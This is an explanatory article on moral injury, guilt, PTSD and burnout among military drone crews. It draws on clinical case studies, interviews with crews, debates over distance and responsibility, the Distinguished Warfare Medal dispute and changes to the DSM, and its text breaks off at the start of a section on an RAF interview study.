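# Moral injury and guilt among drone crews and other remote weapons personnel

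## Remote crews and the idea of moral injury

Moral injury is lasting distress after doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or being betrayed into something that violates one's deep moral beliefs. Clinicians first described it in veterans of ground combat. Once armed drones were in common use, psychologists and military officers began to ask whether it also affects remote crews, who kill or help to kill through a screen, often from another continent. A remote crew consists of pilots, operators who aim the cameras and guide the missiles, and intelligence staff who study the video.

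Some writers hold that distance and a video feed make killing too easy for remote crews and dull their conscience. Others reply that crews watch their targets so closely, and for so long, that a death can trouble them for years. Much of the evidence comes from the US Air Force, which ran or supported many of the studies.

The Air Force's fleet of remotely piloted aircraft grew from about 20 in 2005 to more than 300 in 2020, according to *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, a 2023 research review by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues. Combat patrols rose from 5 a day in 2004 to 65 a day in 2014, and crews carried out roughly 5,900 strikes in Afghanistan between January 2015 and January 2019. Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to study post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), moral injury, depression, burnout and anxiety among drone operators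 and the intelligence staff who support them, according to the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*.

### Who takes part in a strike

A remotely piloted aircraft is a military drone that people fly from the ground. Researchers have mostly studied the crews of two American models, the MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. The pilot flies the aircraft and releases its weapons. The sensor operator runs the camera and guides the weapon with a laser until it hits. A mission intelligence coordinator handles communication between them and the agencies and analysts outside the control station. Analysts at other sites watch the same live video and report what they think they see, such as whether a figure on a roof is armed. They don't operate the weapons, but the decision to strike may depend on how they interpret a few pixels.

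The war in Ukraine has produced a different kind of remote crew, which flies FPV (first-person view) drones. An FPV drone is a small craft that a soldier steers through its camera from the front line, and it usually blows up with its target. Three to six people can be involved in a single strike, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, including the pilot, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to engage. Unlike a Reaper crew in Nevada, these soldiers work within reach of enemy fire. Their drone's picture ends on impact, although a reconnaissance drone may be filming the same spot. Findings about Reaper crews may therefore not hold for them.

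### A strike mission from start to finish

Most missions consist of watching. Tanner Yackley, a former Reaper sensor operator, told the Special Operations Association of America that he learned of each mission about 16 hours beforehand and often did not know whether a strike was likely. On shift he tracked eight screens and several radio channels while keeping the camera on its subject. In one common task, which crews call "pattern of life", they follow a person through daily routines, including time with family and friends, for days or weeks and sometimes far longer. "I'd watch a person go and play with their kids," Yackley said, and the same man might then hug his wife, feed his goats and walk two compounds over to build a bomb.

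If commanders want the person dead, the work changes pace. Campo, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, had the service's support to interview more than a hundred Predator and Reaper crew members who had killed. Campo's *Distance in War* describes how the pilot talks to the unit that requested the strike, gathers details of the target, plans the attack and waits for final permission. Meanwhile the sensor operator keeps the camera on the target and scans for people and buildings that the blast might hit. A crew that doubts the target can still object, and some do.

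Once the crew has permission, the pilot moves the aircraft into position, selects a weapon and releases it. The sensor operator keeps the laser on the target while the missile is in the air. Both watch the same picture on separate screens until the missile hits. Since both take part in the strike, neither can easily hand responsibility for it to the other.

The aircraft then stays overhead while the crew inspects the result, which the military calls battle damage assessment. A fighter pilot is often miles away by then. One of Campo's interviewees recalled how "we zoom in to view the dead body" after a first kill. He went home that night unable to talk to his wife, began a few days later to think about the child who would grow up without a father, and broke down after about two weeks. He sought help because he wanted to know "if God was OK with what I was doing". His story involves no mistake,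 and he understood that the dead man had been trying to kill Americans.

Some strikes also involve mistakes or unforeseen deaths. Norrholm and colleagues, a team of clinicians and researchers that includes a serving Air Force officer, describe "Tom" (a pseudonym), a Reaper sensor operator. Tom's crew had watched an important target for several weeks when they were cleared to fire on the man's farmhouse. Tom guided the missile in. The house collapsed, and someone ran out of the back, visibly wounded, with a motionless toddler over his shoulders. Tom later had intrusive memories of the child's body, nightmares and heavy guilt, and he avoided birthday parties and cookouts. He had sought treatment, so his case illustrates how a strike can harm a crew member, but not how often this happens.

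Remote crews fight a war abroad from a base near their homes and drive home at the end of each shift. Norrholm and colleagues use the Air Force's phrase "deployed in garrison" for this arrangement. Yackley described paying bills and dealing with his homeowners' association, then having to "flip that switch" for a mission on the other side of the world. Soldiers who deploy overseas at least have comrades around the clock and a journey home at the end, while commuting crew members move between war and home every day, usually without being able to tell anyone at home what happened at work.

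### Where the idea of moral injury comes from

Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans at a Department of Veterans Affairs clinic in Boston, coined the term "moral injury." He defined it as a betrayal of what is right, by someone who holds legitimate authority, in a high-stakes situation. For example, a commander lies or sends troops to do something indefensible, and the troops lose trust in the institution they risked their lives for. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) quotes Shay's definition alongside the one that most researchers now use.

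In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues shifted the focus to the soldier's own conduct. They defined moral injury as something that can come from "perpetrating, failing to prevent, bearing witness to, or learning about" acts that violate deeply held moral beliefs.

The two definitions can apply to different people after the same strike. Suppose a missile kills a family because a commander ignored a warning. Shay's definition emphasizes the commander's conduct and the crew's sense of betrayal. Under the definition from Litz and colleagues, the sensor operator could suffer moral injury even if every superior had behaved well, and so could an analyst who saw the family too late. This wider definition suits remote crews, who spend much of their time watching things they cannot stop. Its breadth is also a problem, because almost anyone with a few years on a Reaper crew has seen or heard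 of something terrible, and many of them suffer no lasting harm.

Researchers need to distinguish the morally injurious event from the injury. In *The Importance of Recognizing Moral Trauma in Clinical Care*, VanderWeele and Wortham (2025) call the first reaction moral distress, and they speak of moral injury only when the distress persists. If it seriously impairs a person's life over a long period, they think the term "moral injury disorder" might sometimes be apt, though no diagnostic manual contains such a disorder. They also require that the experience shake a person's grasp of right and wrong, or their sense that they themselves, other people or institutions are good, so a broken rule alone is not enough. A questionnaire that covers only whether someone witnessed a wrong measures exposure to the event but does not show whether the person was injured.

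Guilt and shame are the most common feelings in accounts of moral injury. Guilt is the judgement that one has done wrong, while shame is the judgement that one is a bad person. A sensor operator who thinks "I should have noticed the child" feels guilt about one act, and can perhaps apologise or make amends. If the thought becomes "I am someone who kills children", the operator feels shame, and there is no single act to make amends for.

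Clinicians disagree about whether such guilt is a symptom. Alexander's list of signs includes "inappropriate guilt and shame", along with lost trust, crises of faith, substance abuse and self-harm. But Mattson, Peteet and Maguen (2026) point out that a patient's moral judgement may be accurate. Much trauma therapy works by correcting false or exaggerated beliefs, and a therapist who hurries to correct a true one may only convince the patient that nobody is listening. On their view, guilt after a strike may show a healthy conscience, and patients need help when their distress lasts and does damage, whether or not the judgement behind it is sound.

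### PTSD and burnout

Two other conditions overlap with moral injury in remote crews, and studies sometimes measure one of them and draw conclusions about another.

| | What sets it off | Typical signs | In a remote crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | Exposure to death, serious injury or sexual violence | Intrusive memories, avoidance, low mood, being constantly on guard | Nightmares about a strike seen on screen |
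| Moral injury | An act, omission or betrayal that violates deep moral beliefs | Guilt, shame, sorrow, loss of trust or faith | Years of self-blame over a strike that the rules allowed |
| Burnout | Work itself | Exhaustion, cynicism, loss of effectiveness | Indifference to the job after months of changing shifts |

Shay held that the official description of PTSD fits a person who has been in mortal danger and cannot switch off the habits that kept them alive. Shay thought that PTSD in this pure form rarely wrecks a veteran's life, whereas moral injury does. The argument has extra force for a Reaper crew in Nevada, because nobody was shooting at them, so fear for their own lives cannot be what keeps them awake.

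Still, symptoms alone do not clearly separate moral injury from PTSD, because guilt, shame and loss of trust occur in both. Tom was never in danger, yet a structured clinical interview confirmed that he had PTSD, and the clinicians who described him saw moral injury in the same symptoms. A person can have both, and a study that finds little PTSD does not show that its participants are free of guilt or moral injury.

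Burnout can occur without moral conflict. Yackley spoke of a friend who often worked 12-hour days, and of the "seat lock", which kept experienced operators at work after a shift of eight to twelve hours until someone gave them permission to leave. Someone on that schedule could approve of every strike and still become exhausted and cynical. Researchers may struggle to tell burnout from a troubled conscience, because an exhausted person may also sleep badly, snap at their family and stop caring, which looks much the same from the outside.

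### How the diagnostic manual treats screens and moral problems

For a long time crews faced a simpler objection, that people who only watch video cannot be traumatised. The American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) is directly relevant to this objection, because it requires exposure to a traumatic event, known as Criterion A, for a diagnosis of PTSD. Under the fifth edition, DSM-5, published in 2013, a person can meet this criterion by living through the event, witnessing it, learning that it happened to a relative or close friend, or being indirectly exposed to its distressing details, usually in the course of professional duties.

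DSM-5 added the route through indirect exposure, but exposure through television, films, pictures or other electronic media counts only if it is part of a person's work. A sensor operator or analyst who sees people die on a screen during a shift can therefore qualify, while someone who saw the September 11 attacks on the news does not. Besides meeting Criterion A, a person must have several kinds of symptoms for more than a month to be diagnosed.

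The change has been slow to reach the people it concerns. Norrholm and colleagues describe "Jane", who investigated drone accidents and unintended casualties at an Air Force base and repeatedly watched the same footage to find out what had gone wrong. After three years she became irritable and withdrawn, and later dreamt that she was inside the recorded events. When a clinician told her she had PTSD, she answered, "I just watched videos. I can't have PTSD." Yackley said that some doctors still take the same view because operators never deployed, and that he could spend 25 minutes of a 30-minute appointment explaining what a drone is.

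Moral injury entered the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual only recently, as an addition to an existing category, "Religious or Spiritual Problem". *Rationale for Incorporating Moral Injury into the Religious and Spiritual Problems Z-Code*, a course the association recorded in 2024, set out the case for the change. The association approved it that December and published it in September 2025, renaming the category "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The moral part covers experiences that disrupt a person's understanding of right and wrong, or their sense of the goodness of themselves, other people or institutions.

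This is a Z-code, a label for circumstances that may deserve a clinician's attention but are not mental disorders. Homelessness and illiteracy also have Z-codes. Clinicians can use the new wording to record and address a moral problem, with or without a diagnosis such as PTSD. The Human Flourishing Program (2025), a Harvard research group that worked for the change, described the aim as recognising moral struggles "without pathologizing them". The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's headline, *Moral injury officially recognized as mental health condition*, therefore overstates the change. The code also covers more than moral injury. Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues (2025), in *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem*, include moral dilemmas and moral distress under it, so the number of patients with the code would not show how many have moral injury.

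### How much the weapon decides

Debate about the future of this work is mainly about how much of it machines take over. Military writers describe the degree of automation by a person's place relative to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a human operator has selected. With a person on the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets itself while someone supervises and can stop it. With a person out of the loop, it does so unsupervised.

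American policy distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" with no more human input. This includes weapons that an operator can override, so a person on the loop is supervising an autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the example of "fire and forget" homing missiles, which find their own way to a target that a person chose. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person in the loop.

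These are American terms, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The American wording dates from January 2023 and may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS wants the new version to cover the software that assigns targets to drones as well as the drones themselves.

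The Reaper crews that researchers have studied take part in every step, from the first day of watching to the last second of laser guidance. FPV crews in Ukraine already use software that recognises targets and helps with navigation. Under the American definition, a drone is semi-autonomous if the pilot chooses the vehicle and the software flies the last stretch, but autonomous if the pilot sends it to search an area and it chooses the vehicle itself.

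## The view that distance shields crews or dulls their conscience

The oldest view of remote killing is that killing gets easier as the victim gets farther away. Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, thought a man might feel some anger when slinging a stone, less when firing a musket and even less when firing a cannon. Glenn Gray, an American intelligence officer in the Second World War, wrote that every foot of distance brought "a corresponding decrease in reality". Campo quotes both men in his history of the idea. People who apply this view to drones hope that distance will spare crews distress, or fear that it will make them careless about killing.

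### Grossman's distance argument

The best-known modern version of this view comes from Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and military psychologist. In *Defeating the Enemy's Will*, and at greater length in his 1995 book *On Killing*, he argued that most people strongly resist killing other people, and that armies have to find ways around this resistance. He relied heavily on S.L.A. Marshall, an army historian who reported that only 15 to 20 per cent of American infantrymen fired their weapons in the Second World War unless a leader stood over them. Marshall said the rate reached 55 per cent in Korea and 80 to 95 per cent in Vietnam, after the army began to train soldiers on realistic, man-shaped targets.

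Historians who later went through Marshall's notebooks found no sign that he had ever compiled such figures, so this part of the theory has a weak foundation. The claim about distance has other support. Grossman drew on interviews with veterans and accounts of battles, and found that many soldiers could not shoot an enemy standing in front of them. Fewer held back when they could throw a grenade or fire from farther away, and he found refusals extremely rare among artillery and high-altitude bomber crews. He drew resistance to killing as a curve, highest in hand-to-hand fighting and close to zero for bomber crews.

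Grossman's explanation is that distance allows denial. "From a distance, I cannot hear your screams," he wrote. In his account, the airmen who burned Hamburg in 1943 knew what their bombs did to the people below but could avoid feeling it emotionally.

Besides physical distance, Grossman described several kinds of emotional distance. Cultural distance comes from racial and ethnic differences, which help a soldier see the enemy as less than human. Social distance comes from a lifetime of looking down on a particular class of people. Moral distance comes from a soldier's certainty that his cause is just and that the enemy deserves punishment. Mechanical distance comes from seeing the enemy through a television screen, thermal sight or sniper scope, and Grossman compared its effect to the unreality of a "Nintendo Game". As evidence that seeing a face matters, he cited Israeli research that found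 kidnappers were more likely to kill hostages who wore hoods or blindfolds.

A Reaper crew in Nevada seems to have nearly all of these at once. The target is thousands of miles away, appears only on a screen, usually belongs to another culture and, as far as the crew knows, is fighting for the wrong side. Campo found that Grossman's categories did not cover such crews, so he moved bomber and artillery crews into the middle range and added a "far" category for people who kill from outside the battlefield. Grossman's curve would place them beyond bomber crews, where little or no resistance to killing remains. Campo presented this as an implication of the theory, then tested it in his interviews.

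Grossman noted that civilians who lived through months of bombing in the Second World War broke down at roughly peacetime rates. He concluded that fear of death may not be the main thing that breaks soldiers, and he gave more weight to facing a hostile human being and having to kill one. On this account, remote crews are protected mainly by never meeting the enemy, and less by being safe from return fire.

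The curve describes how readily people kill, which does not settle whether they feel guilty afterward. Someone may fire without hesitation and regret it for years. Other writers have tried to link distance to guilt itself. Nadelson, who studied Vietnam veterans, thought that killing with missiles or from a gunship could become routine and leave fewer disturbing thoughts and dreams. An Israeli sniper told the researchers Bar and Ben-Ari that a man seen through a rifle sight was more or less like something on television. But Campo also cites a contrary finding from the Second World War. The psychiatrists Roy Grinker and John Spiegel observed that guilt about killing chiefly affected heavy bomber crews, the airmen farthest from their victims. If they were right, distance made killing easier but did not always prevent guilt.

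### How responsibility spreads

Grossman thought that killing also becomes easier when an authority orders it and a group shares it. For this he relied on Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s. Milgram told volunteers to give a "learner", who was an actor, a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer. About 35 per cent of volunteers refused to continue to the highest voltage when the learner sat in the next room. That rose to 60 per cent when he was in the same room and 70 per cent when the volunteer had to touch him. Many of those who continued to the end said that they had only done what they were told.

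Milgram's results support the arguments about both distance and authority. They fit less well with the idea of a deep resistance to killing, since 30 per cent of volunteers obeyed even while touching the victim. Grossman also reported that obedience dropped sharply when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. This complicates the comparison with drone crews, because the officer who approves a strike may be as far from the crew as the target is.

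Members of a crew watch one another, so a machine-gun crew almost always fires where a lone rifleman might not. They also share the act, so no one feels fully responsible for it. Crews can pass responsibility up the chain of command too. Gray met many soldiers in the Second World War who believed their oath had relieved them of responsibility. He often heard the line "I freed myself of the consequences for what I do." The psychologist Albert Bandura calls this displaced responsibility and counts it among the ways decent people switch off their moral standards.

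A drone strike leaves its crew plenty of room to shift responsibility. Motherboard's *Don't Blame the Military Drone Pilots* describes a lieutenant in Nevada who recognised children on his screen and wanted to hold his fire. The controller on the ground in Afghanistan answered that he saw the children too, "but when I tell you to shoot, you're gonna shoot". Commanders outranked the pilot and could watch the same video, so a pilot in that position has some reason to think the decision belonged to someone else.

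Evasive language can also dull the conscience. In *The Distance Paradox*, an article on British Reaper crews, Lee cites Bandura's examples of American drone slang, such as "touchdowns" and "jackpots". Lee finds similar language throughout the history of air war. In 1918 the British pilot James McCudden shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards and wrote of "the Hun" and a mass of wreckage, without mentioning the men inside. By the Second World War bombers flew at up to 25,000 feet, and official directives referred to attacking civilian morale when the bombs were falling on civilians' homes. Physical distance and evasive language increased together for most of a century, but Lee believes the Reaper's camera broke this link.

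### Critics and defenders

The most quoted phrase for the worry that distance dulls conscience comes from Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on Extrajudicial, Summary or Arbitrary Executions*, Alston (2010) warned that operators who work thousands of miles from the battlefield, entirely through screens and a remote audio feed, risked developing a "Playstation" mentality to killing, but he cited no study of crews. He asked states to ensure that training taught operators who had never faced battle to respect the laws of war.

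Alston worried more about crews' superiors. In the paragraphs that *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* reprints, he argues that politicians and commanders who can kill without risk to their own forces will be tempted to stretch the rules on who may be killed. Evidence about crews' feelings cannot confirm or refute this argument, because superiors could stretch the rules even if every pilot had a sensitive conscience.

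Other critics were much harsher about crews. The social critic Laurie Calhoun, quoted in *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, wrote that operators learn "to kill in the manner of sociopaths with no feelings whatsoever for their victims". Lee points out that the early critics had done little first-hand research and did not know how much crews could see. Lee himself had access to two RAF Reaper squadrons and drew on 90 interviews, though his article appeared in the RAF's own journal. None of the crew members Campo interviewed accepted the comparison with a video game.

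Defenders of drones see the crews' distance as an advantage. A crew in Nevada cannot be shot down or captured, and Alston acknowledged the appeal of killing at little or no risk to one's own personnel. By his account, proponents also argue that better surveillance and more precise weapons spare civilians. Some see nothing new in the crews' situation. Cummings, a former F-18 pilot, told LiveScience that there is little difference between being "5,000 miles away or 5 miles up", since fighter pilots also see their targets through cameras and screens.

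Greg Bagwell, a retired RAF air marshal, suggested taking 18- and 19-year-olds "out of their PlayStation bedroom" and testing whether they could operate a Reaper, according to PC Gamer's *Retired British Royal Air Force marshal calls for gamers*. He also linked the shortage of operators to stress and mental illness that had led some to quit, which fits badly with the idea that the work resembles play.

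Critics and defenders of drone warfare both tend to assume that crews who are out of physical danger are out of psychological danger too. *Killing in High Definition*, a paper on the people who operate armed drones, attributes this inference to several scholars who oppose the American drone programme, including Calhoun. Critics conclude that crews lack a healthy restraint on killing, while defenders can conclude that the state has found a way to protect its soldiers from one of war's harms. Neither conclusion follows from the crews' physical safety alone.

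### The medal dispute

The assumption that war without physical danger is not quite war affected how the American military honoured its crews. On 13 February 2013 the outgoing defence secretary, Leon Panetta, created the Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone operators, cyber specialists and others whose work from afar had an extraordinary effect on combat. It was the first new combat-related medal in nearly 70 years. According to *New medal for modern warfare sparks strong reaction*, Panetta said that the highest decorations would still go to people who risked their lives, but that drones and cyberwarfare had changed how wars were fought.

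Critics objected that the Distinguished Warfare Medal ranked above the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart, which goes to the wounded. East Idaho News' *New Military Award for Drone Pilots Draws Hill Protest* lists nicknames for the medal, including "the Nintendo Medal" and the "Chair-borne Medal". A retired Green Beret told The Washington Times (2013) that the Pentagon would presumably now award Purple Hearts for carpal tunnel syndrome. The Veterans of Foreign Wars and other groups accepted that drone operators had a tremendous effect on distant battlefields, but asked President Obama to lower the medal's rank in a letter published by VFW (2013).

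Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, halted production on 12 March and cancelled the medal on 15 April. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the medal at first, according to *Hagel Repeals Drone Service Medal* (2013), but now recommended a small device to attach to existing medals. Hagel's memorandum, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Distinguished Warfare Medal Eliminated*, reserved combat medals for those who "incur the physical risk and hardship of combat". In January 2016 the Pentagon introduced the "R" device, a metal letter for "remote" that service members wear on a medal's ribbon.

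Most opponents were arguing about courage, and their argument did not depend on crews feeling nothing. In an article featured in MPR News' *Op-ed pick* (2014), a former sniper and a former pilot wrote that they had come to appreciate drone teams, but "we never once prayed that they be brave". The aviation blog post Jetwhine's *Being There* took the other side, arguing that combat has more than physical consequences and that remote pilots see the faces of the people they kill. Hagel's rule did not allow for non-physical consequences. The doctors who, by Yackley's account, think that operators cannot have PTSD reason in much the same way.

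### Detachment on the FPV front line

Recent testimony from the war in Ukraine supports this view. In the Washington Examiner's *Russia's drone invasion and the grim realities of remote combat* (2026), Jordan O'Brien, a New Zealander who served with Ukrainian special forces, described his experience of flying drones. He had feared a stray bullet in a gunfight, but said flying a drone from a bunker was "a lot easier" because "you're watching someone through a little screen". He felt no qualms about killing the men he watched, even one who had thrown his rifle away.

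O'Brien's account fits mechanical distance better than physical distance, since artillery and enemy drones could still reach his bunker. Moral distance may explain his detachment as much as the screen does. He volunteered at the start of the full-scale invasion and regards killing Russian soldiers as the way to stop it. He can also imagine what his targets go through, and said he could understand why exhausted men with no relief sometimes just stand and let the drone hit them. One wartime interview with a volunteer is evidence that such detachment exists, but not of how common it is or how long it lasts.

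### What the view predicts

If distance shields crews or dulls their conscience, studies should find that guilt is rare among remote crews, and rarer than among soldiers who kill at close range. Guilt should also fall as distance grows, so a Reaper crew in Nevada should report less of it than an FPV pilot a few miles from the target. If the screen acts as a barrier, what appears on it should matter little. A crew that has watched a man with his children for weeks should react much like a crew that first saw him ten minutes before the strike, and sharper video should make no difference. If responsibility passes up the chain of command, crews acting on a direct order should feel less guilt than those who had more say.

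Low rates of guilt would not settle the dispute between critics and defenders, because both expect them. To tell whether distance protects crews or numbs them, a study would also have to examine their conduct, such as whether they object to doubtful strikes and whether they overlook civilians whom a more troubled crew would have noticed.

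## The view that watching and killing by screen wounds the conscience

Writers who hold this view accept that remote crews are farther from their targets than any earlier airmen were, but they deny that this distance protects the crews' consciences. Some attribute the harm to what the camera shows, others to the crews' own safety, the daily drive home or the atrocities that crews watch and cannot stop. These explanations are independent, so one may be right even if another is wrong.

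### Closeness through the camera

Lee calls the crews' position a "distance paradox". Reaper crews worked on a different continent from their targets, but Lee estimates that at full magnification they see a target about as well as a First World War pilot saw an aircraft 100 yards ahead. They also see the death more closely, because that pilot could be thousands of feet above the wreck when it hit the ground.

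The time that crews spend watching adds to the effect. Grossman thought bomber crews could deny to themselves that they were trying to kill any particular person, but a Reaper crew may spend weeks making sure it kills one particular person. An RAF pilot told Lee that he would know exactly when a man ate and when he drove to the mosque, and would watch the man play with his children. After a strike, the crew keeps watching while others bring the body to the family, and sees someone "sob so hard their body is convulsing".

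Drone crews have described watching their targets drink tea, do laundry and defecate. In *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, Enemark suggests that such ordinary acts make a target's humanity hard to deny, and connects this with a First World War sniper who was reluctant to shoot a German soldier taking a bath. The philosopher Michael Walzer explained the sniper's reluctance by saying that a naked man is not a soldier.

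In *Avengers in Wrath*, Blair and House (2017), a former Predator pilot and a counsellor who worked with drone crews, use the term "cognitive combat intimacy" for a crew member's attachment to a human target. It depends on how clear the picture is and how long the crew watches, not on physical distance. An artillery crew firing at a map square has neither a clear view nor time to watch, while a soldier in hand-to-hand combat sees the enemy clearly but briefly. Blair and House think a sniper comes nearest to a Reaper crew, which has a sharp picture and may watch for days.

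They also argue that the job itself demands empathy. To aim a missile well, a sensor operator has to imagine being the person it is about to kill and guess how that person will react. The operator might think, "If I were him, I would sprint when I hear this ..." and move the crosshairs accordingly.

Blair and House describe an extreme case in which a pilot, himself a parent, waited hours until a man walked far enough from his child for a clean shot. The missile killed the man but not the child, who walked back and began to arrange the pieces of the father's body in a human shape. The pilot asked for another crew to take over.

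The clarity of the image and the time spent watching may not matter equally. Tom, the Reaper sensor operator whom Norrholm and colleagues describe, had watched his target for several weeks, but his worst memories were of the toddler's body and the human remains he saw after his missile hit the farmhouse. His case is therefore stronger evidence for harm from seeing the aftermath on camera than for harm from long watching beforehand.

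### Enemark's argument from risk

Enemark gives a different reason for guilt, which would apply even if the picture were poor. Just war theory, the tradition of moral thought about when and how to fight, has two main rules for conduct in war. Fighters must aim at combatants and spare civilians, and the harm they expect to cause must not be excessive for the military gain. Enemark argues that a strike can satisfy both rules and still betray the standards of the person who carries it out. The argument runs as follows:

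1. Most people believe deeply that killing another person is wrong, and civilian life keeps reinforcing the belief.
2. War is an exception because fighters on both sides put their own bodies at risk. They accept that they may die and in return gain permission to kill.
3. Drone crews run no such risk. A sniper may get hurt behind enemy lines and a pilot may crash, but a crew on the ground avoids even the accidents of war.
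4. A crew member may therefore feel that the exception does not apply, and that the killing was closer to slaughter than to war.
5. People who judge themselves in this way may suffer moral injury, even if everyone else considers the strike lawful and just.

Enemark's main witness is Brandon Bryant, an American sensor operator from 2007 to 2011 and one of the first to speak publicly about the work. Bryant's crew once followed five men who were carrying explosives through Afghanistan. The crew waited until the men were asleep, then killed them, which Bryant later called "cowardly murder". When an interviewer asked whether he had PTSD, he answered, "my deal is more moral injury".

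Enemark also distinguishes close air support, in which a drone crew protects troops under attack, from targeted killing, in which it strikes a chosen individual who may be far from any battle and threatens nobody at that moment. Enemark expects targeted killing to cause more moral injury, and suggests that governments could protect crews, and save lives on the ground, by allowing drone strikes only in defence of friendly troops.

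### Whether danger gives permission to kill

The second premise is the weak one. A hired killer who breaks into a guarded house takes a great risk but gains no right to kill. A police marksman who shoots a hostage-taker from a safe rooftop seems justified even though he is in no danger. In both cases the judgement depends on whether the killing protects someone. Blair and House write that a soldier in a firefight must kill or be killed, while drone crews see their own choice as "kill or someone else will be killed".

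Enemark's own distinction between close air support and targeted killing points the same way. If close air support is easier to live with, the danger to the troops below can explain why, but the crew's own danger cannot, since a crew in Nevada is equally safe in both. Enemark could reply that those troops keep the fight mutual. But then the permission to kill would depend on the troops' risk rather than the crew's, and the argument would no longer show that a safe crew lacks that permission.

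The historical examples have a similar problem. Enemark quotes Frank Crozier, a sniper in the First World War, who came to feel that shooting "defenceless men" was murder, and American pilots who disliked attacking Iraqi troops as they fled Kuwait in 1991. Lee quotes McCudden, a British pilot who hated to shoot down a German who had not seen him, because it offended "what little sporting instincts I have left". These men all ran some risk, and McCudden died within months. They were troubled because their victims could not fight back. An infantryman who crept up on five sleeping men might feel the same disgust as Bryant, despite the danger to himself.

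Crew members who believe that a warrior must share the danger may feel guilty for killing in safety, whether or not the belief is sound. Enemark aimed to draw attention to this possibility, not to measure how many crew members hold the belief. When Lee's interviewees describe guilt, they dwell on the people they hurt. One sensor operator found it harder to deal with enemy fighters who survived a strike wounded than with those who died, because of the thought that "we did that to them".

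Safety may also trouble crews. A frightened soldier who shoots the wrong person can plead that there was only a second to decide, but a crew that had hours to look and was not under fire has less of an excuse, even if the mistake was just as honest. Norrholm and colleagues similarly suggest that drone pilots who could not save troops on the ground may feel a different guilt from other survivors, because the pilots felt more in control and were in less danger.

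In *Remotely Piloted Air Systems and Moral Injury*, a master's thesis written at the British Defence Academy, RAF wing commander Woolley (2025) argues that soldiers who travel to a war zone adjust their sense of right and wrong as they approach the danger, and come to accept that they may have to kill to protect themselves or their comrades. In this account, crews who stay at home keep their peacetime morality, which leaves them more vulnerable to moral injury when they kill. Woolley adds that a service drawn from a society that condemns killing should expect some moral injury, and that its complete absence might indicate a serious problem in the RAF's culture.

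### Between war and home

If peacetime morality makes killing harder to bear, going home every day should make it harder still. Combat veterans often struggle after a deployment to reconcile being a good soldier with being a good person. Enemark argues that drone crews face this conflict after every shift, because going home to their families keeps reminding them that killing is ordinarily wrong.

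A crew member told Lee that his crew had fired at two men. The men heard the missile coming, and one threw himself on top of the other. The crew member believed they were father and son. "They were just men like me," he said. After his 38-minute drive home, someone would hand him a baby.

Blair and House write that, in their experience, the war follows crews home, and that outsiders have it backwards when they imagine people who live in peace and play at war. Apart from leave and temporary postings, crews spent years never more than 72 hours from the possibility of killing someone. Nobody knows how long a person can keep switching between war and home, and Blair and House call the ability "an untested appliance".

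Guilt among these crews is hard to separate from tiredness. One husband told Lee that his wife, an RAF crew member, came home after an intense period of work and almost collapsed in tears. He put it down partly to exhaustion and partly to that day's operation. Talking at home can help, and Blair and House would rather crew members told their spouses about a strike than carried it alone.

### Watching without being able to help

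Crews can suffer without killing anyone. "Simmo", an RAF sensor operator, spent three days on an outdoor trip with local schoolchildren. Eighteen hours after he got back, he watched a prisoner being beheaded and could do nothing to stop it. Lee calls this "powerless witnessing" and considers it one of the situations most likely to cause moral injury.

The victims may also be people the crew is supposed to protect. Ross, an RAF mission intelligence coordinator, was watching over a US Marine, Corporal Matt Richard, when Richard bent down and an explosion filled the screen. Ross knew of the death before the family did, and he asked himself what he had missed and how he could have stopped it. He said he still recalled it more than any other event and was glad it was never far from his thoughts. Lee also heard that calling off a strike can be harder on a crew than carrying it out, because a dangerous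 person remains free to kill.

A US Air Force surgeon told NPR that nearly one in five imagery analysts had witnessed a rape in the previous year, and that some airmen reported more than 100 incidents of rape or torture. Lee repeats these figures but gives no details of the survey behind them.

This explanation fits the wider definition of moral injury from Litz and colleagues, which includes failing to prevent a wrong and witnessing one. Even under this definition, not every horrified witness is morally injured. Simmo describes shock at someone else's cruelty, while Ross blames himself. *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 370 people by the US Air Force's own researchers, gives some support for the role of witnessing. It found that events involving non-combatants or a sense of responsibility had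 especially strong links with scores for witnessing wrongs.

### The ten RAF interviews

One British study examined moral injury in Reaper crews directly. The researchers analysed interviews with ten RAF personnel, seven men and three women, who worked as pilots, sensor operators and mission intelligence coordinators. The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewer had topics to cover but could follow the conversation. Using thematic analysis, the researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into recurring themes.

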